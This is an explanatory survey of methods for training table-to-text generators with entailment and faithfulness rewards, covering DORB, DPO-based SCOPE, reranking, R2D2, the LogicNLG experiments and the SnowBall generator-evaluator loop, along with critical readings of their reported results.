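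The shortcut is safer on WebNLG, where the reference is supposed to state all the given facts and nothing else. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) used it there with a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI, a collection of ordinary text pairs. Entailment was one of three rewards, along with BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap. *DORB* trained on one reward at a time instead of combining them with fixed weights. After every ten training batches, it chose the next reward with a bandit algorithm, which tries the options and comes to favour those that have worked best, based on how much validation scores had improved. A hierarchical version first picked the score that lagged most, then chose a reward to improve it.

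The test set has some categories that also appear in training and some that are new:

| Training | BLEU, familiar | BLEU, new | Entailment, familiar | Entailment, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 63.14 | 22.56 | 99.27 | 88.16 |
| Entailment reward only | 63.28 | 22.49 | 99.84 | 90.57 |
| Three rewards in rotation | 63.00 | 22.58 | 99.56 | 91.83 |
| Three rewards, bandit | 63.46 | 23.23 | 100.13 | 92.35 |
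| Three rewards, hierarchical bandit | 63.38 | 23.21 | 100.21 | 92.40 |

Scores can exceed 100, presumably because of the length factor. On familiar categories, the maximum-likelihood model left almost no room for improvement. On new categories, the entailment reward alone added 2.4 points, and the hierarchical bandit added 4.2. However, the same classifier supplied both the reward and this score, so the gain could partly reflect texts that suit the classifier.

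Human ratings offer some independent support for combining the rewards. On a five-point scale for relevance, which included whether the text mentioned the facts, the hierarchical bandit scored 4.81 and a model trained on ROUGE-L alone scored 4.61. On new categories, the bandit scored 3.68 and a model trained by rotating the rewards scored 3.49. Pasunuru and colleagues did not ask people to rate the model trained only on entailment or the maximum-likelihood model, so the ratings don't isolate what the entailment reward contributed.

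### Training on selected sentences

A simpler approach is to generate many sentences, keep those that the classifier accepts and continue maximum-likelihood training on them. Of the four medal sentences, the generator would train on the two true ones as if people had written them. For a single round of samples, this gives the same update as the policy gradient with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. SnowBall, which generates text from formal queries, runs this kind of selection in a loop.

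Filtering throws the rejected sentences away, although they show the generator what to avoid. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, uses them by training on pairs. It was designed for human preferences, but a classifier's verdicts can supply the pairs instead, with an accepted sentence $Y^+$ and a rejected sentence $Y^-$ for the same table. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(Y^+ \mid T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y^+ \mid T)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(Y^- \mid T)}{p_{\text{ref}}(Y^- \mid T)}\right)$$

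Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the accepted sentence becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best possible generator for that problem has a known form:

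$$p^*(Y \mid T) = \frac{1}{Z(T)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(Y \mid T)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(Y,T)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(T)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log (p^*/p_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(T)$. Nobody can calculate $Z(T)$ in practice, but it depends only on the table, so it disappears when we subtract the reward of one sentence from that of another. The standard model of preferences says that people prefer $Y^+$ with probability $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, and inserting the two rewards produces the DPO loss. All the sentences exist before training starts, so their probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters and ordinary gradients work.

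The two Canada sentences would make an especially useful pair. Their first four words contribute equally to both terms and cancel, so the choice between "gold" and "medals" drives the update. *LoV3D* (2026), a system for interpreting brain scans, generates four candidate reports for each case, scores them with a program and pairs the best with the worst. If even the best candidate scores too low, the correct report replaces it.

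In *SCOPE* (2025), Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues applied DPO to data-to-text generation without using a classifier to label the preferred and rejected texts. They considered automatic detection of unfaithful text too unreliable, so they created the rejected texts themselves, sampling each word usually from a generator given the data and sometimes from a language model without it. The preferred text was always the human-written reference. With Llama 2-7B, the score from Dušek and Kasner's NLI check rose from 46.4 to 51.9 on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with highlighted cells, and from 79.4 to 83.4 on WebNLG. People who compared outputs for 125 ToTTo tables judged the new model more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary fine-tuned model more faithful in 15.2%.

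The mixture had to be chosen carefully because, if the unfaithful texts were too similar to the references, the generator lowered the probability of both and began to repeat itself. The DPO loss can fall even when both probabilities do, since it depends only on the gap between them. Near-identical pairs like the Canada sentences therefore have a drawback as well as an advantage. Even at the chosen settings, BLEU for Llama 2-7B on E2E fell from 41.8 to 38.7.

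### Reranking leaves the generator unchanged

A classifier can also choose among finished sentences while the generator is in use. In *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020) used a fine-tuned GPT-2 model to produce five candidate texts for each input. A RoBERTa classifier labelled each candidate as accurate or as having an omission, a repetition, a hallucination or a wrong value. They ranked accurate candidates first and used the generator's probabilities to break ties.

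The researchers created the errors in the classifier's training data automatically by deleting a text's shortest sentence, duplicating a sentence, inserting one from another text or swapping a value. The classifier reached F1 scores of 97% to 98% on these kinds of errors. On real outputs and human references, it agreed with expert labels in 87.5% to 92.5% of cases, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a sample with many difficult cases.

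Reranking raised the share of WebNLG texts that crowd workers judged accurate from 80.0% to 84.0%, or six more texts out of 150. BLEU changed little, from 52.9 to 52.4. Reranking does not change the generator, so the same input would still produce the same candidates. If all five are wrong, the classifier cannot select a correct one.

*Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) answers questions from retrieved documents by searching through possible answers. An NLI model's score guides the search, with a heavy penalty for contradictions. The paper calls this score a reward but does not use it to train the generator.

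### One model that writes and detects errors

In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) avoided sampling during training by giving the generator false sentences with known labels. They made these by replacing a name or other entity in each human-written reference with either another entry from the same table column or a wrong continuation from an ordinary generator. The generator being trained, a version of T5, then learned both to write the original sentences and to detect the replacements.

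The training loss has three parts. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of the original sentence. A detection loss trains the model to label each word or the whole sentence as original or corrupted. An unlikelihood loss directly lowers the probability of the replacement words. For a replacement word with probability $p$, it adds $-\log(1-p)$, which is about 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. The words around the replacement keep their ordinary likelihood loss, so the model doesn't learn to avoid them.

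Three people judged 200 outputs from each dataset. The share of faithful outputs rose from 61.3% to 68.7% on FeTaQA, which requires full-sentence answers to questions about a table, and from 81.0% to 83.2% on ToTTo. On LogicNLG, which requires comparing and counting, it rose from 40.67% to 41.17%, or three more favourable judgments out of 600.

The replacements work poorly for LogicNLG because the changed sentence can still be true. In a table of Olympic figure skaters, Regine Heitzer came second and Petra Burka third. If the reference says that Heitzer outranked Burka, replacing Burka with almost any other skater leaves the sentence true, and only the winner, Sjoukje Dijkstra, makes it false. The method still labels every replacement as an error, so it trains the generator to avoid true comparisons. Eisenschlos and colleagues had the same problem when they swapped names to make practice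 data for their classifier.

The detection task may also have contributed less than the method's name suggests. On FeTaQA, Nan and colleagues found that an entailment classifier accepted 74.8% of outputs after ordinary fine-tuning and 77.9% after the full method, but the unlikelihood loss without detection also reached 77.9%. Detection without the unlikelihood loss gave between 74.0% and 77.1%, depending on the settings. These differences are small given that the classifier rejected 14% of the human references and accepted 36% of their corrupted versions.

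### Cost, signal and wrong verdicts

| Route | When the classifier runs | What the generator learns from | Effect of a false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient or GRPO | on new samples throughout training | a score for each sentence | a false sentence can become more probable |
| Filtering | before each round of training | the accepted sentences | a false sentence becomes a reference |
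| Preference pairs | before training | the difference between two sentences | training can favour one false sentence over another |
| Reranking | every time the generator is used | nothing | one output may be wrong |
| R2D2 | never | labelled words | none, but corruption can mislabel true sentences |

In reinforcement learning, the verdicts cover the mistakes that the generator is making now, including new ones that appear during training. But this requires a steady supply of fresh samples and verdicts. The *DORB* runs took about a day on one graphics processor, but the generator had only 5.9 million parameters. Filtering and preference pairs can reuse each verdict many times, which makes it easier to use a slow, accurate judge, such as a language model that reasons step by step. But the stored sentences gradually stop resembling what the generator writes, unless someone generates and judges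 a new set.

R2D2 needs no sampling during training. Its column replacements produced 413,247 false sentences from LogicNLG's 21,873 references, but using more of them did not always help, and three to five per reference usually worked best. The errors come with word-level labels, but they may not be the ones the generator would make.

A more detailed verdict could make reinforcement learning similarly precise. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained language models to label each input fact as correct, incorrect or omitted in a text, and to list any extra facts. In one example, a text about Marie Curie gets three facts right and one wrong, omits one and adds two. Its precision is 3/6 and its recall 3/5, whereas a yes-or-no classifier would reject it without these details. On artificially made WebNLG errors, their best model reached an average F1 score of 91.7%, but about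 81% on extra facts, which were the hardest to find. GPT-5.1 with a prompt averaged 59.2%. They used the labels as feedback for correcting texts, so it remains open how well the labels would work as a reward.

When the classifier wrongly rejects a true sentence, filtering only removes it from the training data, but GRPO and preference pairs can make the generator less likely to write it. Filtering can still leave the generator with no sums to imitate if the classifier rejects every sentence that contains one. With yes-or-no verdicts, a preference pair favours a false sentence over a true one only if the classifier misjudges both. Repeated mistakes of the same kind are more dangerous than scattered ones, especially in reinforcement learning, where the generator can learn to write whatever the classifier wrongly accepts.

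### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent examples of training table-to-text generators on entailment verdicts are hard to find. The closest is *OpenGenAlign* (2025), in which Zhang, Song and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to judge outputs for data-to-text generation, summarisation and question answering. This produced 33,000 preferences, which agreed with human judgments 81% of the time. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in reinforcement learning, which improved the generators. But o3 judged outputs on four measures, so the reward combines faithfulness with other qualities. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Song and Gardent among work on preference- or reward-based training for structured prediction and data-to-text generation.

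The same methods are more common in neighbouring fields. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses an NLI reward to train a model that reasons from medical evidence. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to video captioning, the task Pasunuru and Bansal started with. A large vision-language model splits each generated caption into claims and checks them against the video, and the captioner learns from the results through GRPO. Checking against the video removes the need to assume that a human caption entails every true statement about it.

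Much of the recent reinforcement learning on tables uses questions with a single correct answer, so a program can check the model's answer against it. *Can GRPO Boost Complex Multimodal Table Understanding?* (2025) trains on such answers and lists table summaries and descriptions among the tasks it does not fully address. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) also trains on short answers because simple rules can check them. A sentence such as "Canada obtained the most gold medals" has no single correct answer, since many other sentences about the same table would be equally true.

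## What happened when LogicNLG trained generators for logical truth?

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tried to train generators directly to write logically true sentences about tables. They built the LogicNLG dataset, trained language models on it in the usual way, and then added either a reward for sentences that passed a check or a penalty for false ones. Each method slightly improved the score closest to its training signal, but most of the other scores fell and the text became noticeably less fluent.

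### 37,000 true sentences

Chen and colleagues built LogicNLG from TabFact by keeping only the entailed statements from the complex channel, whose writers had to draw on several rows. This gave them 37,015 sentences about 7,392 Wikipedia tables, or about five per table. They used 28,450 for training, 4,260 for validation and 4,305 for testing. Most of the tables are about sports, politics or entertainment.

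One table lists six cup matches that Fulham, an English football club, played in 2002. One of the five sentences paired with the table gives 7,563 as the lowest attendance at a match that Fulham won. To write that sentence, a generator has to pick out the wins and find the smallest crowd among them. Another sentence identifies Fulham's only defeat. Sentences elsewhere in the dataset compare entries, add or average numbers, put events in order, or state what two entries have in common.

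A generator receives a table and its title but isn't told which fact to state. A true sentence can therefore get a low BLEU score if it states a fact that isn't in the references, even though Chen and colleagues compared each output with all five reference sentences for its table.

### SP-Acc, NLI-Acc and Adv-Acc

BLEU and perplexity don't measure whether a sentence is true, so Chen and colleagues added three measures of what they call logical fidelity. Two of them use an automatic judge to evaluate the sentence $\hat{Y}$ that the generator writes for a table $T$.

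SP-Acc uses a semantic parser, which translates a sentence into a program and runs it on the table, much like the Latent Program Algorithm. SP-Acc is the share of generated sentences for which the top-ranked program, $P_{\text{best}}$, returns true:

$$\text{SP-Acc} = \mathbb{E}_{(T,\hat{Y})}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(P_{\text{best}} \to \text{true})\,\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The parser's ranking model learned only from the training sentences, which are all true, so it had no examples where the correct verdict was "false".

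NLI-Acc uses Table-BERT, trained on both the entailed and the refuted statements in TabFact. It is the share of generated sentences to which the classifier gives an entailment probability above 0.5:

$$\text{NLI-Acc} = \mathbb{E}_{(T,\hat{Y})}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(p_{\text{NLI}}(\hat{Y} \mid T) > 0.5)\,\big]$$

Chen and colleagues reported scores from both a parser and a classifier because the parser was more sensitive to errors in numbers and the classifier to errors in meaning. Both were weak, with accuracies of only 60% and 65% on pairs of true and altered sentences.

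Adv-Acc needs no automatic judge. Crowd workers took the reference sentences and changed as few words as possible to reverse their logic, for instance by turning "more" into "less". The new word had to be about as common as the old one, so "1" could become "2" but not "9999". The generator passes if it gives the original sentence $Y$ a higher probability than the altered one, $Y_{\text{adv}}$:

$$\text{Adv-Acc} = \mathbb{E}_{(T,Y,Y_{\text{adv}})}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(p(Y \mid T) > p(Y_{\text{adv}} \mid T))\,\big]$$

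Guessing would score 50%. The labels are more reliable than an automatic judge's, but Adv-Acc isn't computed on the generator's own output. A generator could assign higher probability to the true version of a sentence it was given and still write false ones.

Researchers kept using the two automatic metrics for years. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Knowledge Filter for Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, reported beating the previous best system by 1.4 points in SP-Acc and 0.7 in NLI-Acc.

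### The reward came from the parser

Chen and colleagues used the NLI classifier only to evaluate the generators, not to train them. For reinforcement learning, they took the reward from the semantic parser, which gave a sentence 1 if its top-ranked program returned true and 0 otherwise. Nan and colleagues list LogicNLG among work that uses NLI as a training objective, but this is accurate only in the broad sense that the parser also tests whether a table supports a sentence.

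The parser supplied both the reward and SP-Acc, so a higher SP-Acc could mean that the generator had learned to produce sentences that score well with the parser, whether or not they are true. NLI-Acc is a more independent check because the generator never trained on the classifier's outputs.

The reinforcement-learning method scores each word separately. At position $i$, the generator samples a word $y_i$ and completes the sentence by always taking the most probable next word. The parser then judges the whole sentence. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, training raises

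$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{i+1},\dots,y_n}\big[r(Y,T)\big]\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},T)\Big]$$

Suppose the sentence so far is "Canada obtained the most". A correct parser gives a reward of 1 if the generator samples "gold" and completes the sentence with "medals", and 0 if it samples "medals" and stops. The word that makes the sentence true or false gets its own score, whereas in GRPO every word shares the score of its sentence. But the score is a noisy estimate, because Chen and colleagues used only one completion for each sampled word. The objective also has no baseline, so the generator learns only from sentences that the parser accepts.

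The second method, adversarial regularisation, doesn't use a judge at all. A program finds the names and numbers in a reference sentence $Y$ and randomly replaces them with others from the table to make a false sentence $Y_{\text{adv}}$. Training then raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second:

$$\log p_\theta(Y \mid T) - \lambda \log p_\theta(Y_{\text{adv}} \mid T)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. As in R2D2, a swap can leave a sentence true, and the penalty then discourages a correct comparison.

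The formula has two further weaknesses. First, the penalty covers the whole sentence. If "3" replaces "1" in "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", the penalty also lowers the probability of "more gold medal than Mexico" after the wrong number, although those words are good English. Second, the penalty never levels off. Halving the probability of a wrong word improves the objective by $\lambda \log 2$, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. With R2D2's unlikelihood loss, the first change improves the objective by about 0.4 and the second by only 0.001, so training soon stops lowering the probability of words that are already improbable.

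Chen and colleagues mixed ordinary maximum-likelihood training into both methods to keep them stable, and chose the balance that gave the best Adv-Acc on the validation set. This favours the regulariser, which trains on altered sentences much like those used to measure Adv-Acc. A different balance might have given reinforcement learning a higher SP-Acc or kept it more fluent.

### Small gains and a large loss of fluency

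The main experiments used the small and medium versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The table compares ordinary maximum-likelihood training, the two methods above, and coarse-to-fine generation, in which the generator writes an outline first. Lower perplexity is better, and BLEU-3 counts matching runs of up to three words.

| Model | Training | Perplexity | BLEU-3 | SP-Acc | NLI-Acc | Adv-Acc |
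|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Maximum likelihood | 8.8 | 12.6 | 42.1 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| Small | Adversarial regularisation | 12.1 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
| Small | Reinforcement learning | 11.3 | 9.1 | 43.1 | 67.7 | 61.9 |
| Small | Coarse-to-fine | – | 13.3 | 42.7 | 72.2 | 64.9 |
| Medium | Maximum likelihood | 6.8 | 14.2 | 44.7 | 74.6 | 64.3 |
| Medium | Adversarial regularisation | 10.1 | 10.8 | 44.1 | 73.0 | 65.4 |
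| Medium | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 10.0 | 45.5 | 73.3 | 63.7 |
| Medium | Coarse-to-fine | – | 14.6 | 45.3 | 76.4 | 66.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the medium model's SP-Acc from 44.7 to 45.5, or about 34 more accepted sentences out of 4,305. Its NLI-Acc fell from 74.6 to 73.3, or about 56 fewer. Differences of this size could be due to chance, although the small model shows the same pattern, and Chen and colleagues found that the scores changed little when they repeated training from different starting points. Even if the gain in SP-Acc is real, the system that computes SP-Acc also supplied the reward, and neither of the other two measures confirms the gain.

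The loss of fluency is much clearer. The medium model's BLEU-3 fell 30%, from 14.2 to 10.0. Its perplexity rose from 6.8 to 10.0, so the typical probability it gave each token in the reference sentences dropped from about 0.15 to 0.10.

Adversarial regularisation had a similar effect. It raised Adv-Acc by 2.4 points for the small model and 1.1 for the medium one, but lowered SP-Acc and NLI-Acc for both. The medium model's perplexity rose to 10.1.

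Using a better model helped far more than either training method. The strongest generator that Chen and colleagues trained from scratch had an SP-Acc of 38.9 and an NLI-Acc of 57.3. Small GPT-2 scored 3.2 and 11.4 points higher, and medium GPT-2 added another 2.6 and 5.9. BLEU-3 also improved. Reinforcement learning raised the score it targeted by only about a third as much as moving from small to medium GPT-2 did.

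### Is word order the problem?

Chen and colleagues blamed these poor results on the order in which generators write. In "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", the 2 is Colombia's three silvers minus Canada's one. The number logically depends on "more", "silver" and "Canada", but a generator that writes from left to right must choose the number before it writes those words, and cannot change it afterwards.

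Some early choices make it harder for the generator to finish with a true sentence. After "Colombia has 2", it can still form a true sentence by adding "more silver medals than Canada" or "fewer gold medals than Canada", but after "Colombia has 5", no simple comparison in the table works.

Writing from left to right makes the task harder but not impossible. A good enough generator could select a comparison internally before it wrote the number. Chen and colleagues thought the loss of fluency under the two training methods confirmed their diagnosis, but an unreliable reward and a penalty that never levels off could also explain it.

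Coarse-to-fine generation tests the diagnosis more directly. The program that finds names and numbers replaces them with blanks, which turns a reference into a template such as "___ obtained ___ more gold medal than ___". The generator learns to write the template first and then the full sentence, so it has already written "more gold medal than" when it chooses the first name and number. It still chooses the number before naming the second country, so Chen and colleagues called the method an imperfect remedy. The generator can also reword the template as it fills in the blanks, which avoids some of the grammatical errors that a fixed template causes.

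This method uses only maximum likelihood, with no reward or penalty for truth, yet it had the best results overall. For the medium model, it raised NLI-Acc to 76.4 and BLEU-3 to 14.6. Its SP-Acc of 45.3 was only 0.2 points below that of reinforcement learning, which had used the parser's output in training. The BLEU-3 gain may partly be an artefact. Chen and colleagues suggested that filling each blank with a complete name produces more matching phrases, and BLEU-1, which counts single words, fell slightly.

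Stronger classifiers did not confirm the gain in truthfulness. Liu, Dong and colleagues (*PLoG*, 2022) rescored the published outputs of the two small models with TAPEX and TAPAS. TAPEX accepted 46.0% of the sentences from ordinary training and 44.6% of those from coarse-to-fine generation, and TAPAS accepted 45.5% and 45.6%. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (*LoFT*, 2023) also used TAPEX and got 45.0% and 44.1%. The 3.5-point advantage that coarse-to-fine generation had given the small model under Table-BERT therefore disappeared. Liu and colleagues could not rescore the reinforcement-learning model because its outputs had not been published, so it is unclear how that method would have scored with a stronger classifier.

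Zhao and colleagues attribute both false and repetitive sentences to a lack of control in the task itself, since a table entails an enormous number of sentences and LogicNLG doesn't tell the generator which one to write. In *Logic2Text* (2020), some of the researchers behind LogicNLG made a similar argument and gave the generator a logical form to put into words.

Later results also suggest that writing from left to right was not the main obstacle, because better models given some precomputed arithmetic did well while still writing in that order. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5 and BART and added each number's rank and the column sums and averages to the input. People judged 55.0% of the larger T5 model's sentences and 49.5% of BART's to be fully correct when the models had only maximum-likelihood training.

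Generators that don't write strictly from left to right still make factual errors. Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, tested LLaDA, which starts with a fully masked sentence and fills it in over several steps. They gave it highlighted cells from ToTTo tables, checked 30 outputs by hand and found 47% faithful. After fine-tuning, 27% were faithful and 40% named the wrong entity. The study can't isolate the effect of writing order, because LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and the largest left-to-right model in the comparison has 1.3 billion. ToTTo also rarely requires inference.

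### What people made of the sentences

Chen and colleagues also asked computer science graduate students to rate a sample of 200 generated sentences. The students sorted them into four groups:

- nonsense, usually because of repetition or broken grammar
- wrong, for a fluent sentence with false logic
- partially correct, for a sentence with several facts of which at least one was right
- correct, for a sentence that was both fluent and true

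Even for the best model, only slightly more than 20% of sentences were fully correct, far below its automatic scores. Reinforcement learning and adversarial regularisation both produced more nonsense than ordinary training, so the fall in BLEU cannot be explained only by true sentences in unfamiliar wording. Coarse-to-fine generation produced more correct and partially correct sentences without adding nonsense. This is better evidence for the method than the rescoring results.

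The best model did well at ordering events and relating two entries to each other, and reasonably well on superlatives and counts. It did much worse on claims that only one entry had some property, and it could not calculate sums or averages. Some errors were simple. For a table of basketball games, GPT-2 wrote that the Golden State Warriors had played Seattle twice, although the table listed one such game. It also correctly wrote that the game with the lowest attendance took place after the one with the highest.

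The 20% figure is hard to compare with later human evaluations because standards vary between studies. Nan and colleagues' evaluators judged 41% of R2D2's LogicNLG sentences faithful, while Zhao and colleagues' evaluators judged 71.5% faithful. The best system in the second evaluation plans its sentences with logical forms and reached 75%.

The experiment also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Whole tables were often too long for GPT-2 and contained much that was irrelevant, so Chen and colleagues gave it only the columns that matched the reference sentence. If the reference was "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", the generator received the nation and gold columns but not silver or bronze, which was a strong hint about what to write. A real user has no reference sentence to select columns with. All the GPT-2 models had the same help, so the comparison between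 training methods is still fair, but the models' absolute scores are probably too high.

The LogicNLG models are also very small by current standards. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, asked newer models to write statements with words such as "all", "most" and "no" about artificial tables of 15 rows. People judged 96.5% of the statements from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to be true, compared with 56.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. None of the models was trained further for the task. The tables were small and tidy, and the models could choose what to say about them, so these figures don't show how the models would do on LogicNLG. Lin, Yu and colleagues, in *LogToP*, still found the results of existing large language models unsatisfactory on logical table-to-text generation.

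## How does SnowBall train a generator and its evaluator together?

In the LogicNLG experiment, the semantic parser stayed the same while the generator trained on its feedback. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic-Consistency Text Generation from Semantic Parses*, retrained the evaluator as well. Their system, SnowBall, also gives the generator a formal expression that specifies what the sentence should convey, so the generator doesn't have to pick a fact from a table.

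Shu and colleagues used two datasets. Spider pairs SQL queries with English questions, and Logic2Text pairs logical forms with English statements. For the medal table, a query in the style of Spider would be

`SELECT nation FROM medals ORDER BY gold DESC LIMIT 1`

This query sorts the nations by gold medals, highest first, and returns the top one, so the generator should write "Which nation won the most gold medals?" The generator doesn't have to compare any numbers, because the database does that when it runs the query.

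The evaluator is a second model built on BART, and it works like an NLI classifier. It reads a formal expression and a sentence and scores how well they match. The score doesn't measure whether the sentence is true of the table, since a question can't be true or false, and a statement can match a false logical form. For example, "Mexico won the most gold medals" matches a form with that meaning even if the medal table contradicts both. An entailed sentence requires a form that is true when run on the table and a sentence that matches the form, and SnowBall's training addresses only the second requirement.

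### The loop

1. The generator trains by maximum likelihood on seed data, the pairs of expressions and sentences that people wrote.
2. A program alters the expressions by rule. In the medal query, it could change DESC to ASC, which puts the lowest number of golds first.
3. The generator writes several candidate sentences for each altered expression.
4. The evaluator scores the candidates, and the best one becomes the partner of the altered expression.
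5. Both models train again on the enlarged data, and the next round begins.

Shu and colleagues published their code as *relogic*. Its example script for the smaller version of BART runs five rounds. In each round, the generator makes ten passes through its data and the evaluator makes five, at one-twentieth of the generator's learning rate.

The evaluator influences the generator only by choosing its new training sentences. This is the filtering method described earlier, run repeatedly with an evaluator that changes between rounds. It is useful because altered expressions are easy to produce, while human-written pairs are scarce. Altered expressions can also correct an imbalance in the training data. If people mostly ask about the highest value in a column, a generator can learn to write "most" whenever a column is sorted, and the altered expressions add examples that call for "fewest".

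### Crossed pairs

The evaluator needs mismatched pairs as well as matched ones, and SnowBall gets both from the same alteration. With the original medal query and the altered one, there are four combinations:

| Query | "Which nation won the most gold medals?" | "Which nation won the fewest gold medals?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original (DESC) | positive | negative |
| Altered (ASC) | negative | positive |

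Each query paired with its own sentence is a positive example, and each query paired with the other query's sentence is a negative one. The negatives are useful because they closely resemble the positives. Every sentence appears once with each label, so the evaluator can't do well by recognising how false sentences are worded. TabFact's rules for workers were meant to prevent the same shortcut.

But only the original pair comes from a person. SnowBall assumes the other three labels without checking them, and they are right only if the generator's text expresses the alteration.

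Suppose it ignores the change and writes "Which nation won the most gold medals?" for the ASC query too. Both sentences are now the same, so each query appears with that sentence twice, once as a positive and once as a negative. The evaluator's loss on such a pair is

$$-\log p - \log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. The evaluator therefore moves towards uncertainty about a pair that it should accept and another that it should reject. The generator fares worse, because its new training pair directly teaches it that ASC means "most".

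When the generator ignores an alteration, two of the four labels are wrong. If it ignores 30% of the alterations and gets everything else right, 15% of the evaluator's labels are wrong, compared with 30% of the generator's new pairs. The evaluator can learn the right distinction from labels that are 85% correct and then choose better candidates in the next round, so the loop can in principle improve on its own data. But a generator's mistakes tend to cluster. If it ignores one kind of alteration every time, exactly half of the evaluator's labels for that kind are wrong, and the evaluator can't learn anything about it from them. Reranking helps only if at least one candidate reflects the change and the evaluator already ranks it above the others.

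### BLEC

To measure the results, Shu and colleagues designed Bidirectional Logic Evaluation for Consistency (BLEC), which uses hand-written rules and no trained model. BLEC extracts keywords from the formal expression, such as operations and numbers, and looks for words in the sentence that express them. It also checks in the other direction. For a set $D$ of expressions $F$ and generated sentences $Y$, the score is the share of pairs without a mismatch:

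$$\text{BLEC} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(F,Y)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the rules find no mismatch between } F \text{ and } Y\big]$$

In an example on the metric's code page, *BLEC*, the logical form means that most rows with 194 in the "start" column have a day power of 1,000. The generated sentence says that most of the day power was 1000w but puts the start "in the 190s". It fails by these rules because the 194 is missing. It also attributes the numbers to someone named Jim Clark, although the table is about media in the Quad Cities, and a check on operations and numbers cannot detect that error. According to the code page, a pass means only that the rules found no known error.

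Across 15 sets of samples, BLEC had a correlation of 0.66 with human labels (p = 0.007). With so few sets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The correlation is between set averages, so it is better evidence for using BLEC to compare systems than for trusting it on a single sentence.

### Five rounds of results

The table gives BLEC scores on the test sets before the loop and after each round, followed by human consistency scores before the loop and after round 4.

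| Score | SQL, BART-base | SQL, BART-large | Logic2Text, BART-base | Logic2Text, BART-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEC, before the loop | 76.4 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| BLEC, round 1 | 78.6 | 91.3 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEC, round 2 | 78.5 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| BLEC, round 3 | 84.1 | 91.8 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| BLEC, round 4 | 79.7 | 93.2 | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| BLEC, round 5 | 78.1 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 88.5 |
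| Human, before the loop | 22 | 75 | 83 | 86 |
| Human, round 4 | 45 | 74 | 85 | 78 |

Shu and colleagues report a relative gain of 10.1% for BART-base on SQL. The score rose 7.7 points, from 76.4 to a peak of 84.1 in round 3, then fell to 78.1 by round 5.

The gain also comes from the best of five rounds, chosen by test-set score. *relogic* acknowledges this and recommends choosing the round on a separate development set. It reports the scores needed to do so for Logic2Text, where round 2 was best on the development set for both models. On the test set, round 2 gives BART-base 88.6, up 0.7 points, and BART-large 85.2, down 1.5. Averaging the five rounds also avoids selecting the best one. On average, BART-base gained 3.4 points on SQL and BART-large gained 0.8, while both models stayed within half a point of their starting scores on Logic2Text.

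The human scores are stronger evidence for the loop on its weakest model, BART-base. Its score on SQL rose from 22 to 45 after four rounds, even though its BLEC score had risen by only 3.3 points by then. BART-large's human score fell from 75 to 74 on SQL and from 86 to 78 on Logic2Text. The eight-point fall is uncertain because annotators agreed less on Logic2Text (a kappa of 0.48, against about 0.7 on SQL), but the human scores give no evidence that the loop helped BART-large.

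Shu and colleagues point out that noise in the added data could harm the stronger evaluator. This is plausible because a strong evaluator may already be more accurate than the labels SnowBall adds, while a weak one can learn a lot even from partly wrong examples.

They also noticed that the generated sentences became less natural. BLEC doesn't detect this, since a clumsy sentence passes if it contains the right keywords. The decline may be because altered queries often retrieve information nobody would want, and the generator then trains on sentences about those queries.

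Using a larger model and training one model on both datasets together each helped more than SnowBall's loop. Without any extra rounds, BART-large scored 15.4 BLEC points higher than BART-base on SQL, and its human score was 75 instead of 22. The gain from combining the datasets suggests that human-written pairs, even from a different formal language, help more than generated ones.

### SnowBall on unfamiliar combinations

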